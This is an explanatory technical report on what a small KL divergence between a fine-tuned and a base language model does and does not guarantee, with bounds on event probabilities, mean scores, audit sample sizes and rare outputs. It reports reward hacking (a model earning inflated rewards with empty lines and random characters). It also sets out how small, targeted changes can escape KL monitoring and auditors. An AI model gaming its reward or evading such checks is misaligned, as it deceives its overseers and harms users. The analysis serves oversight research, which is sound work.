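# Does a small average KL divergence guarantee a small change in behavior?

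## KL divergence, the penalty built on it, and what counts as behavioral change

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers often use it when they take a language model that already writes fluent text and train it further to give answers that earn a high score. They subtract from that score a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the version they started with. When the score imitates human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most implementations still use this penalty.

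Researchers also monitor the KL value as a diagnostic. Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Researchers tend to treat a small value as evidence that the model behaves much as it did before. Whether it is good evidence depends on what the value averages over and what counts as similar behavior.

### From tokens to responses

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a response, software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

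π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on the method, starts from this product of token probabilities. The product shrinks very quickly as responses get longer. If every token in a 500-token response had probability one half, the response would have a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵¹, which is still more than zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about real models, whose response probabilities can be astronomically small while remaining positive. In this sense every response is possible for a language model, and training can only make responses more or less likely.

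### The definition, on three responses

Let π0 stand for the base model, meaning the model before the training in question, and π for the trained model. (Elsewhere "base model" often means a network fresh from its first training on web text. The starting point in RLHF is usually a later version that has already learned to follow instructions, so a small divergence from it leaves open how far that version had already moved.) For one prompt, the definition is

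KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose someone describes a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, and suppose that only three responses are possible.

| Response | Base model | Trained model | Likelihood ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) |
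|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell from a description." | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.092 |
| "Probably, but check a guide." | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.21 | +0.066 |
| "Yes, eat it." | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | +0.080 |

The contributions add up to 0.054 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them gives KL(π0‖π) = 0.037 nats, and the two directions can differ far more than they do here. If training removed "Yes, eat it" altogether and divided its one percent proportionally between the other two responses, KL(π‖π0) would be about 0.01 nats, but KL(π0‖π) would be infinite. The penalty in RLHF uses KL(π‖π0), which weights each response by how often the *trained* model gives it. As Lambert describes, the penalty is heavy where the trained model puts substantial probability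 on something the base model rarely produces. Removing a rare behavior, good or bad, adds very little to the penalty.

### Two averages and a sum

The calculation above averages over the trained model's own responses to one prompt. A reported KL figure also averages over prompts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes out both averages, computing the divergence between the two models' responses to each prompt drawn from the prompt distribution and then averaging the results. An average KL of 0.1 nats could therefore mean 0.1 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. Prompts outside the chosen set don't affect the figure.

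The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the KL for whole responses exactly equals the expected sum of the KL at each token, given the text that the trained model has written so far. This chain rule makes the choice of unit important, because a KL of only 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 500-token response.

Training code uses the same sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied to each token as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for it. For a single sampled token, that difference is only a noisy estimate of the KL at that point.

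A KL divergence of 1 nat per response means that the trained model's responses are typically (in the geometric mean) e, or about 2.7, times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. Another way to judge the size of a divergence is to compare it with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Mroueh proves that the resulting distribution diverges from the base model by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.96 for six samples. So 1 nat is roughly the divergence that comes from picking the best of six. Ziegler and colleagues allowed much more when they trained models to continue a story in a given style. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful sentiment, on continuations of only 24 tokens. By the best-of-n formula, these targets correspond to picking the best of about 1,000 and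 60,000 samples.

However, the same KL divergence does not always have the same effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the two methods.

### What training with the penalty maximizes

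The score comes from a reward model, which is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and fit the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₂))), where U₁ and U₂ are the two scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

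The score U is a proxy reward that stands in for the true utility V, which is how good the response really is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes U = V + X, where X is the reward error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such an error. In that study, people made small edits that improved summaries of Reddit posts. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger of two reward models, which was biased toward longer summaries, gave it the higher score only 62.6 percent of the time.

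Fine-tuning with a KL penalty then looks for the π that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π0),

with both terms averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence. The source of the reward makes no difference to the form: *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for training on human preferences and for training on answers that a program can check.

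This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of U − β·log(π/π0) over the trained model's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of log(π/π0) − U/β, or, in one logarithm, of log[π / (π0·exp(U/β))]. The values π0·exp(U/β) do not in general sum to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution:

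π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(U(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity left to minimize is KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the minimum occurs when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only at π = π*. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, derives the same formula in a different way and shows that the optimum is unique for each prompt.

The trained model in the mushroom example is such an optimum. The formula produces it if, compared with "I can't tell from a description", the reward model scores "Probably, but check a guide" 0.34β higher and "Yes, eat it" 1.76β higher. Halving β with the same rewards raises the probability of "Yes, eat it" from 5 percent to 21 percent, and the KL from 0.054 to 0.51 nats.

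At the optimum, the likelihood ratio of a response is exp(U/β)/Z, which depends on the response only through its score. If a rare response and a common one have the same score, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence. On that reading, a response's prior probability always affects the result, but a high enough score can outweigh a low prior.

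Real training only approximates π*, because nobody can enumerate all responses. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the true optimum in one artificial task, and found a significant gap between it and the trained model after two million training samples, though longer training largely closed it. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. They therefore set a target KL instead, and used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2 percent per update until the measured divergence reached the target. Researchers have to measure how far a model has moved, because they can't infer it from β alone.

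### Why developers use the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the model's responses varied, to keep them coherent and on topic when the reward concerns only style, and to stop the model from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. The last reason has become the dominant one. Kwa and colleagues, for example, say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the consequences of reward errors.

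Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the standard case, in which people compare responses that all come from the starting model. A reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, and fitting it favors accuracy on the kinds of response that appear in the data. As training shifts the language model toward other kinds, the scores become less reliable, and even unlimited comparisons between the old responses would not fix this. They propose correcting for the shift by giving each old comparison a weight built from likelihood ratios. But their bound on the remaining error grows with the largest possible weight, and a small average KL does not limit that weight.

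The failure that the penalty is meant to prevent is well documented. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, using progressively weaker penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a cruder case, in which early training runs taught a model to get inflated rewards by producing empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings. The KL divergence spiked at the same time, so in this case it did reflect the change in behavior.

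The case for the penalty therefore has two steps. Small KL means that the trained model's responses resemble those the reward model learned from, and this resemblance means that the reward model's scores can be trusted. The first step can fail because KL is an average, which can be small when most responses resemble the old ones but a few do not. Gao and colleagues note in their discussion that extremely small but well-targeted changes to a model could alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

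### Four meanings of a small change

Whether such a change would count as small depends on the standard, and at least four are in play.

By one standard, a change in behavior is small if no event changes much in probability. An event is any set of responses, such as all refusals or all responses that contain a telephone number. Total variation is the largest such change. In the mushroom example it is 0.10, which is the drop in the probability of "I can't tell from a description". KL divergence is best suited to this standard, because Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is small when KL is small.

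A developer may care instead about the average of some score, such as true utility or harm done. That average depends on the size of outcomes as well as their probability. If "Yes, eat it" does 1,000 units of harm and the other responses do none, the expected harm rises from 10 units to 50, although no event's probability has changed by more than 0.10. How far an average can move depends on how extreme the score can get and how quickly the probability of extreme scores falls as they become more extreme.

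Safety researchers often ask instead how many times more frequent a rare event has become. "Yes, eat it" became five times as frequent. An event that goes from one response in a million to one in ten thousand becomes a hundred times as frequent, although its probability rises by less than 0.0001. A service that sends a hundred million responses a day would then produce 10,000 such responses daily instead of 100.

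The last kind of behavioral change is change on the prompts that people actually send. A small value of any quantity above on the prompts in the average does not by itself guarantee a small value on other prompts. If a developer measured KL only on requests to summarize news articles, it could be exactly zero even if the trained model told everyone who asked about the mushroom to eat it.

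## What a small average KL does guarantee

A small KL divergence gives its firmest guarantee about the probabilities of events. Pinsker's inequality holds for any two distributions:

TV(π, π0) ≤ √(KL(π‖π0) / 2),

where TV is total variation. At 0.02 nats the right-hand side is 0.10, so no event can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. For the mushroom prompt, with its KL of 0.054 nats, the ceiling is 16 points, and the largest actual change was 10.

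### Events, on one prompt and on average

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. Pick any event, such as a refusal, and ignore everything about a response except whether the event occurred. Ignoring detail cannot increase KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for a yes-or-no outcome. If the event has probability a under the trained model and b under the base model, the KL of that outcome is

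∫ (a − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, taken from b to a.

Since t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². The change from b to a is therefore at most √(KL/2).

The limit is nearly exact for events with a probability near one half. If the base model refuses 60 percent of the time and the trained model 50 percent, and nothing else changes, the KL is 0.0204 nats, almost the minimum that Pinsker's inequality allows for a change of 10 points. Usually, other things change too. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, splits the total KL into a part from the change in the event's frequency and parts from changes among the responses with the event and among those without it. If most of the KL comes from rewording refusals, the refusal rate must change by less than the limit.

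Averaging over prompts calls for one more step. Jensen's inequality implies that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), a paper on reinforcement learning, applies Pinsker's inequality to each situation separately and then Jensen's to the average. With prompts x as the situations, the chain is

E[TV(x)] ≤ E[√(KL(x)/2)] ≤ √(E[KL(x)]/2).

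*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the same two steps to limit how much an update can change an agent's reward and costs. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a paper on the safety of language models, uses them to compare a model's responses to unsafe prompts before and after some of its components are removed.

The result applies to the average over prompts, so a few prompts may still account for most of the change. But KL is never negative, so a small average limits how many prompts can change drastically. If the average is no more than 0.02 nats, at most one prompt in a hundred can have a KL of 2 nats or more.

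Guaranteeing a small change in behavior on every prompt would require a limit on the largest KL. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an influential reinforcement learning paper, uses such a limit, which applies to every situation the agent could face. The practical algorithm limits the average instead, which the paper calls a heuristic approximation. The two constraints performed similarly in its experiments, but similar task performance doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior in every situation.

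### What the event bound assumes

The KL in these inequalities is the true average over the prompt distribution, but developers estimate it from a sample. If one prompt in ten thousand has a very large KL, a test on a few hundred prompts will probably miss it. *ThinkSafe* gives a similar caution about its own bound. The bound requires a small average error over the whole population of prompts, which training on finite data may not achieve, and it does not carry over to other prompt distributions.

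The KL must also compare the distributions that responses are actually sampled from. Software often samples at a reduced temperature, which favors likely tokens, or drops unlikely tokens altogether. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe training code that samples this way but computes the KL penalty from the unmodified probabilities, so the logged value is a biased estimate of the divergence between the models.

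The mismatch is worst under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.51 and "no" with probability 0.49, and training swaps these probabilities. The KL is 0.0008 nats. A user would hardly notice the change in sampled answers, but under greedy decoding every "yes" would become a "no".

The bound limits improvement as much as deterioration. If the base model gives harmful answers to 30 percent of some set of requests, an average KL of 0.02 nats on those requests keeps the rate between 20 and 40 percent. Latif and colleagues make this point about a related bound, which limits the change in a model's unsafe rate based on how far its weights have moved. They warn that the bound does not certify safety.

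### Above two nats

Pinsker's inequality becomes useless at 2 nats, where its ceiling reaches 1, because no probability can change by more than that anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a ceiling below 1:

TV(π, π0) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(π‖π0))).

Canonne reproduces the short original proof. Let R be the base model's probability of a response divided by the trained model's. Let V be the amount by which R exceeds 1 and W the amount by which it falls short of 1, with each set to zero otherwise. Then R = (1 + V)(1 − W), because at least one of V and W is always zero. The averages of V and W over the trained model's responses both equal the total variation (TV). Since −KL is the average of log R over the same responses, Jensen's inequality gives −KL ≤ log(1 + TV) + log(1 − TV) = log(1 − TV²), which implies the result.

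For very small KL, the Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling is about 1.4 times Pinsker's. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above about 1.6 nats. Jensen's inequality extends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound to averages over prompts in the same way.

This improvement has little practical value. The new ceiling is 93 points at 2 nats. At 6 and 10 nats, the targets Ziegler and colleagues chose for their story models, it is 99.9 and 99.998 points. Reporting 10 nats therefore shows almost nothing about the probability of any particular event, although the inequality does establish that the two models overlap a little.

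### Average scores

Mean scores have a bound of their own, which remains informative at larger divergences. It requires the score to be sub-Gaussian under the base model with some scale σ, which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, if s is the score and m its mean under the base model, the condition is

log E[exp(λ(s − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ,

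with the average taken over the base model's responses. Mroueh shows that the mean score under the trained model then differs from m by at most σ·√(2·KL).

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that, for any function f of the response, KL is at least E[f] under the trained model minus log E[exp(f)] under the base model. Choosing f = λ(s − m), and writing Δ for the change in the mean, gives λΔ ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2·KL)/σ gives the bound for increases, and negative values of λ give the same bound for decreases. If the same σ works for every prompt, Jensen's inequality again lets us use average KL.

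At 0.02 nats, the mean score can move by at most 0.2σ. If scores follow a normal distribution, a shift that large moves the average response from the 50th percentile of the base model's scores to the 58th. At 10 nats the limit is 4.5σ, and the base model would score that far above its mean about once in 250,000 responses.

| Average KL (nats) | Largest average change in an event's probability, Pinsker | The same, Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest change in a sub-Gaussian score's mean |
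|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.04σ |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20σ |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.45σ |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 1 (no limit) | 0.93 | 2.0σ |
| 10 | no limit | 0.99998 | 4.5σ |

Training can reach the limit when the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base model. The optimal trained model described earlier, with probabilities proportional to π0·exp(U/β), then raises the mean reward by exactly σ·√(2·KL). In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of KL. Mroueh connects this result with the bound and argues that no algorithm could exceed the bound while the reward remains sub-Gaussian under the base model.

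The same theorem applies to any score, including the true utility V, whatever reward the developer used in training. If V is sub-Gaussian under the base model, training that ends at a KL of 0.02 nats from that model cannot lower V's mean by more than 0.2σ, however bad the proxy reward. This is the best theoretical reason to find a small KL reassuring. Mroueh also proves a tighter upper bound on gains in V when the proxy increasingly overestimates V as the model moves away from its starting point.

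How useful this bound is depends on the assumption about tails. A score with a fixed range always satisfies it. If the score is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, σ is at most one half, and the bound reduces to Pinsker's. But if the range is wide, the bound can still allow a large change. In the mushroom example, harm runs from 0 to 1,000 units, so the bound allows the mean to rise by 165 units, while the actual rise was 40. Reward models, as Mroueh notes, usually have no fixed range, because their last layer can output any number.

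For scores with somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh gives the limit σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures the extra weight in the tail. If c equals σ, the second term adds only 0.02σ at 0.02 nats, but at 10 nats it adds 10σ and is the larger term. When tails are heavier than any exponential, no bound of this kind holds, and the catastrophic Goodhart theorems apply. A developer cannot verify the tail condition by sampling, because it covers scores too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

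### KL as evidence

KL divergence also measures how quickly an auditor could tell the two models apart. Suppose the auditor knows both models' probabilities exactly and receives independent responses from one of them, without knowing which. Each response's log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports one model over the other, and these ratios add across responses. If the responses come from the trained model, the average ratio per response is the KL divergence.

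At 0.001 nats per response, 100 responses give the auditor 0.1 nats of evidence on average. Starting from even odds, the auditor would typically end at about 1.1 to 1 in favor of the right answer. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation over the whole batch to at most 0.22, so no test can flag the trained model more than 22 percentage points more often than the base model. If the auditor accepts a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the audit will miss the trained model at least 72 percent of the time.

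Canonne uses the same reasoning to find how many coin tosses it takes to recognize a biased coin. For a KL of 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality shows that a test needs at least 1,280 responses to have an error rate of 10 percent in each direction. For an error rate of 1 percent, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a higher minimum, about 3,200. The true number can be higher still. If the only difference is that refusals fell from 52.2 to 50 percent, which is also a KL of 0.001 nats, the best test needs about 3,300 responses for a 10 percent error rate and 10,800 for 1 percent.

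The best test compares likelihood ratios. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that when both models are equally plausible beforehand, the number of responses needed to tell them apart is proportional to log(1/δ)/h², where δ is the tolerated error and h² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of difference between distributions. Since h² is never more than half the KL, a small KL guarantees that detection takes many responses.

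A large KL does not guarantee that an observer can tell two distributions apart quickly. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) describes an extreme case where the KL is infinite but an observer may need arbitrarily many samples. For a language model, this would be a response that the base model never gives and the trained model gives once in a billion responses. An auditor would need about a billion responses to see it.

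Prior expectations matter in such cases too. Pensia and colleagues analyze an outcome that is impossible under one hypothesis and has probability ε under the other. An auditor who starts out thinking the outcome is probably impossible needs on the order of 1/ε samples to do usefully better than that initial guess, because seeing the outcome once proves that it is possible. If the auditor instead starts out confident that the outcome is possible, the auditor needs more samples, by a factor that grows with that confidence, because only a long run without the outcome can change the auditor's mind.

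These limits apply to an auditor who sees only sampled responses to prompts from the same distribution. Some services also return token probabilities, which carry more information. *Logprob tracking*, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), sends one prompt repeatedly to two services, requests a single token each time, and tests whether the reported log-probabilities differ by more than chance would explain. A positive result shows that the two services are not identical, but the difference may be too small to matter to users.

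An audit that finds no difference should therefore count as little evidence of similarity beyond the KL figure itself. A sample of 100 responses would probably not reveal the difference, but a service that sends 100 million responses a day at 0.001 nats each produces 100,000 nats of evidence daily, which makes the difference unmistakable.

### Outputs that the base model cannot produce

If the base model gives a response probability zero and the trained model gives it a positive probability, KL(π‖π0) is infinite. So if the KL is finite, the trained model can't produce any response that the base model couldn't. This guarantee seldom applies to language models, because they normally give every response a positive probability. It can matter when the software sets some probabilities to exactly zero, for example by allowing only responses in a fixed format.

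The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions, and proves a bound for the opposite direction. In this report's notation, the trained model's total probability of outputs that the base model never produces is at most 1 − exp(−KL(π0‖π)). At 0.02 nats, the bound still allows up to about 2 percent of the trained model's outputs to be ones the base model never produces.

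### Rare events and the worst outcomes

The event bound limits the change in an event's probability in percentage points, so how useful it is depends on how common the event was. If a model refuses half of a set of requests, a change of 10 points leaves its behavior recognizable. If it reveals private data once in a million responses, an increase of 10 points would make it reveal the data in about one response in ten, which is 100,000 times as often.

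Pinsker's inequality overstates this danger because its proof replaces t(1 − t) with 1/4, which is accurate only when the probability t is near one half. For rare events, t(1 − t) is much smaller, so the same change in probability requires a much larger KL. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined inequality that accounts for this. At 0.02 nats, it lowers the bound on the change in the one-in-a-million event's probability from 10 percentage points to about 4. An exact calculation lowers the bound further, though the event could still become thousands of times as frequent.

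The guarantee weakens in a similar way for anyone concerned with the worst outcomes. Take a score with a fixed range, and consider its average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that for any one situation this average can change by at most

(range of the score) × TV / α,

and therefore by at most the range times √(KL/2)/α. The division by α arises because an outcome within the worst 1 percent counts a hundred times as much in that average as it does in the overall mean.

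At a KL of 0.02 nats, the overall mean can change by at most a tenth of the score's range, and the average over the worst half by at most a fifth. For the worst tenth, the bound is the full range, so it doesn't limit the change. To guarantee that the average over the worst 1 percent changes by no more than a tenth of the range, this bound requires a KL of at most 0.000002 nats.

Fukazawa and colleagues respond by training agents to maximize an objective that includes the average score over the worst tenth of outcomes, along with a term that keeps the agents close to the recorded actions. In one simulated walking task, their agent averaged 616 points overall and 145 over its worst tenth of episodes. A rival method that also stayed close to the recorded actions but maximized only the mean averaged 411 overall and 5 over its worst tenth. The methods differ in other ways, so we can't attribute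 the gap to the objective alone, but the rival's result shows that a respectable mean can occur alongside a very poor worst tenth.

A tighter bound would not fully remove this weakness, because the worst responses can change a lot even when the KL is small. Suppose harmful responses score 0 and all others score 1, and training raises the frequency of harmful responses from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The average score over the worst 1 percent of responses falls from 0.9 to 0, but if nothing else changes, the KL is only 0.014 nats.

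## Making rare outputs common at little cost

Suppose the base model produces some kind of output with probability q, and a trained model produces it with a larger probability p. The smallest KL divergence that allows this increase determines the exact limit on how common a rare output can become.

### The cheapest change

Fix one prompt and let A be the event, for example all responses that reveal a password. For a response in A, the likelihood ratio is the product of two factors: p/q, which is the change in how often A occurs, and the change in that response's share of A. Outside A, the first factor is (1 − p)/(1 − q) instead. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained model's responses gives

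KL(π‖π0) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p·K₁ + (1 − p)·K₀.

Here K₁ is the KL divergence between the two models' responses within A, and K₀ is the same quantity for responses outside it. Neither can be negative, so the total KL divergence is smallest when both are zero. This happens when the change multiplies the probability of every response in A by p/q and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The total is then the sum of the first two terms, written kl(p, q).

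A simple reward would produce this model. If every response in A earns a bonus b and all responses otherwise score the same, the optimal trained model rescales the two groups in exactly this way and multiplies the odds of A by exp(b/β).

Raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to 0.47 percent produces only a small KL divergence. The likelihood ratio is 4.7 billion, but its natural logarithm is only 22.3. Weighted by the response's new probability, 0.0047, that logarithm contributes 0.105 nats. All other responses become about half a percent less likely, which contributes −0.005 nats, so the total is 0.100 nats.

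When q is much smaller than p and p is itself small, the KL divergence is close to p·(log(p/q) − 1). Kwa and colleagues use a similar approximation, α·log(α/q), for a model that copies the base model except that it gives one chosen output a fraction α of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) points out that KL averages over all outputs, so changes in the tail need not raise it proportionately. Some other measures, such as chi-squared divergence or a cap on the likelihood ratio, penalize such changes far more.

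### How common a rare event can become

The formula for kl(p, q) also limits how far p can rise. Multiplied out, it is

kl(p, q) = p·log(1/q) + (1 − p)·log(1/(1 − q)) − H(p),

where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The middle term is never negative and H(p) is never more than log 2. Since the full KL is at least kl(p, q), it follows that

p ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + log 2) / log(1/q).

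*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) derives the bound this way and shows that it also holds when p, q and KL are all averages over prompts.

The bound is convenient but loose at small divergences, where log 2 (about 0.69) is much larger than the KL itself. Solving kl(p, q) = KL numerically gives the exact maximum.

| Probability under the base model | Maximum at 0.02 nats | At 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
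|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.29% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.15% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.10% | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |

For the one-in-a-trillion event, the simple bound is 2.9 percent at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, which is six times the true maximum. At 10 nats, the bound is almost exact.

An output's initial rarity does little to limit how likely it can become. Suppose one event has a starting probability q of one in a million and another has one in a trillion. If each is made as likely as a KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows, the second ends up only 2.5 times rarer than the first, because the limit depends on log(1/q), which only doubles from 13.8 to 27.6. Making the one-in-a-trillion event certain would take 27.6 nats. Over a 500-token response, that averages 0.055 nats per token, which might look harmless in a training log.

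A developer would need to keep the KL at or below 0.000014 nats to guarantee, from KL alone, that a one-in-a-million event becomes no more than ten times as frequent. A training run that noticeably improves a model is unlikely to stay within that limit.

Concentrating the change on a few prompts only slightly reduces how common a rare event can become overall. Suppose the KL divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.1 nats. An event that starts at one in a trillion on every prompt can then reach 39 percent of responses to the affected prompts, or 0.39 percent of all responses. If the change is spread evenly, it can reach 0.47 percent.

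The KL divergence stays small only if the event is broad enough. Many different responses reveal a password, and their probabilities add up. But an exact string can be so improbable that even the logarithm of its probability is large in magnitude. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high reward and considered a model that outputs the best one 1 percent of the time. The base model's log-probability for that sequence was about −1,340, so the change would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

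### A billion responses

If a service sends a billion responses from the base model, the expected count of the one-in-a-trillion event is 0.001, so the event will almost certainly never happen. After the change with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the expected count is 4.7 million. The total variation distance is 0.47 percent, and about 995 of every 1,000 responses come from the same distribution as before.

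Ordinary testing of the trained model would probably catch this if the testers use the right prompts and recognize the output. A sample of 1,000 responses to those prompts would contain about five examples, and the chance of it containing none is below 1 percent.

A smaller increase in the same event's probability, from one in a trillion to one in a million, requires a KL divergence of only 0.000013 nats. A test of 10,000 responses would miss the event 99 percent of the time, yet the billion responses would contain about 1,000 examples. Deployments of this size are realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that people may encounter a one-in-a-million behavior thousands of times a day.

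### Removing a behavior

Setting p to zero gives the smallest KL divergence needed to remove a behavior altogether. If the base model shows the behavior with probability m, the smallest change divides m among all other responses in proportion to their original probabilities, and its KL divergence is −log(1 − m).

A model that asks a clarifying question in 10 percent of its responses could stop doing so with a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats. It could drop a behavior it shows half the time with a divergence of 0.69 nats. Suppose the base model, when asked about the wild mushroom, adds a warning to call poison control in one response in a thousand. Removing the warning requires a divergence of 0.001 nats, and an auditor who knew what to look for would need to read about 3,000 responses without it to be reasonably confident that it was gone. Removing twenty such warnings, each in a different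 one-thousandth of responses, requires 0.02 nats.

Removing bad behavior that is already rare also lowers the training objective very little. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that a KL penalty forces a trade-off. The optimal model keeps some probability of every output the base model could produce, so pushing bad outputs below that level must lower the objective. The argument is correct, but if the optimal model produces bad outputs with probability m, eliminating them lowers the objective by only β·(−log(1 − m)), or about 0.001β for a one-in-a-thousand behavior.

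KL is also a poor measure of how thoroughly safety training has worked. Making a one-in-a-thousand failure a hundred times rarer requires a KL of at least 0.00094 nats, and eliminating it requires at least 0.00100. A developer could not use a measured KL value to tell whether training had eliminated the failure or only made it rarer.

### Possible models and likely ones

These calculations describe models that could exist within a given KL. Whether training produces one of them depends first on the reward.

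For the one-in-a-trillion event to reach 0.47 percent at the optimum, its bonus must be 22.3β. The average reward then rises by 0.105β and the penalty takes back 0.100β, so the objective improves by only 0.005β. That is a weak incentive. The outcome is also very sensitive to the size of the bonus. At 15β the optimal probability is about three in a million, while at 30β it is 91 percent, and the KL is then 25 nats, which anyone monitoring it would notice. With a fixed β, then, a rewarded rare output would land near half a percent only by coincidence. (Rewards with no upper limit are another matter, which the catastrophic Goodhart theorems address.)

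This changes with a KL target, like the ones Ziegler and colleagues set. If the reward depended only on a bonus for a single rare event, the optimal model at that target would produce the event at the maximum rate shown in the table.

Training must also sample the output, because reinforcement learning works by making well-rewarded samples more likely and cannot directly reinforce a response that never appears. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models in a puzzle world where the researchers knew the right answers exactly. The algorithm sampled attempts in groups. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all, and the expected number of groups in which the action succeeded predicted which runs would learn it. A run had even odds of learning the action when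 that expected number was about 35.

Taken at face value, that threshold would require roughly 35 million sampled responses for a one-in-a-million output and 35 trillion for a one-in-a-trillion output, if their probabilities stayed fixed until then. The two million samples in Ziegler and colleagues' run would be expected to include the first output twice and the second not at all. The number 35 probably doesn't carry over to large models, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used models of at most 85 million parameters and found that the threshold depended on the learning rate, model size and choice of algorithm. But a model of any size has to produce an output before direct reinforcement can make that output more common, so direct reinforcement can't produce many of the most extreme changes in the table.

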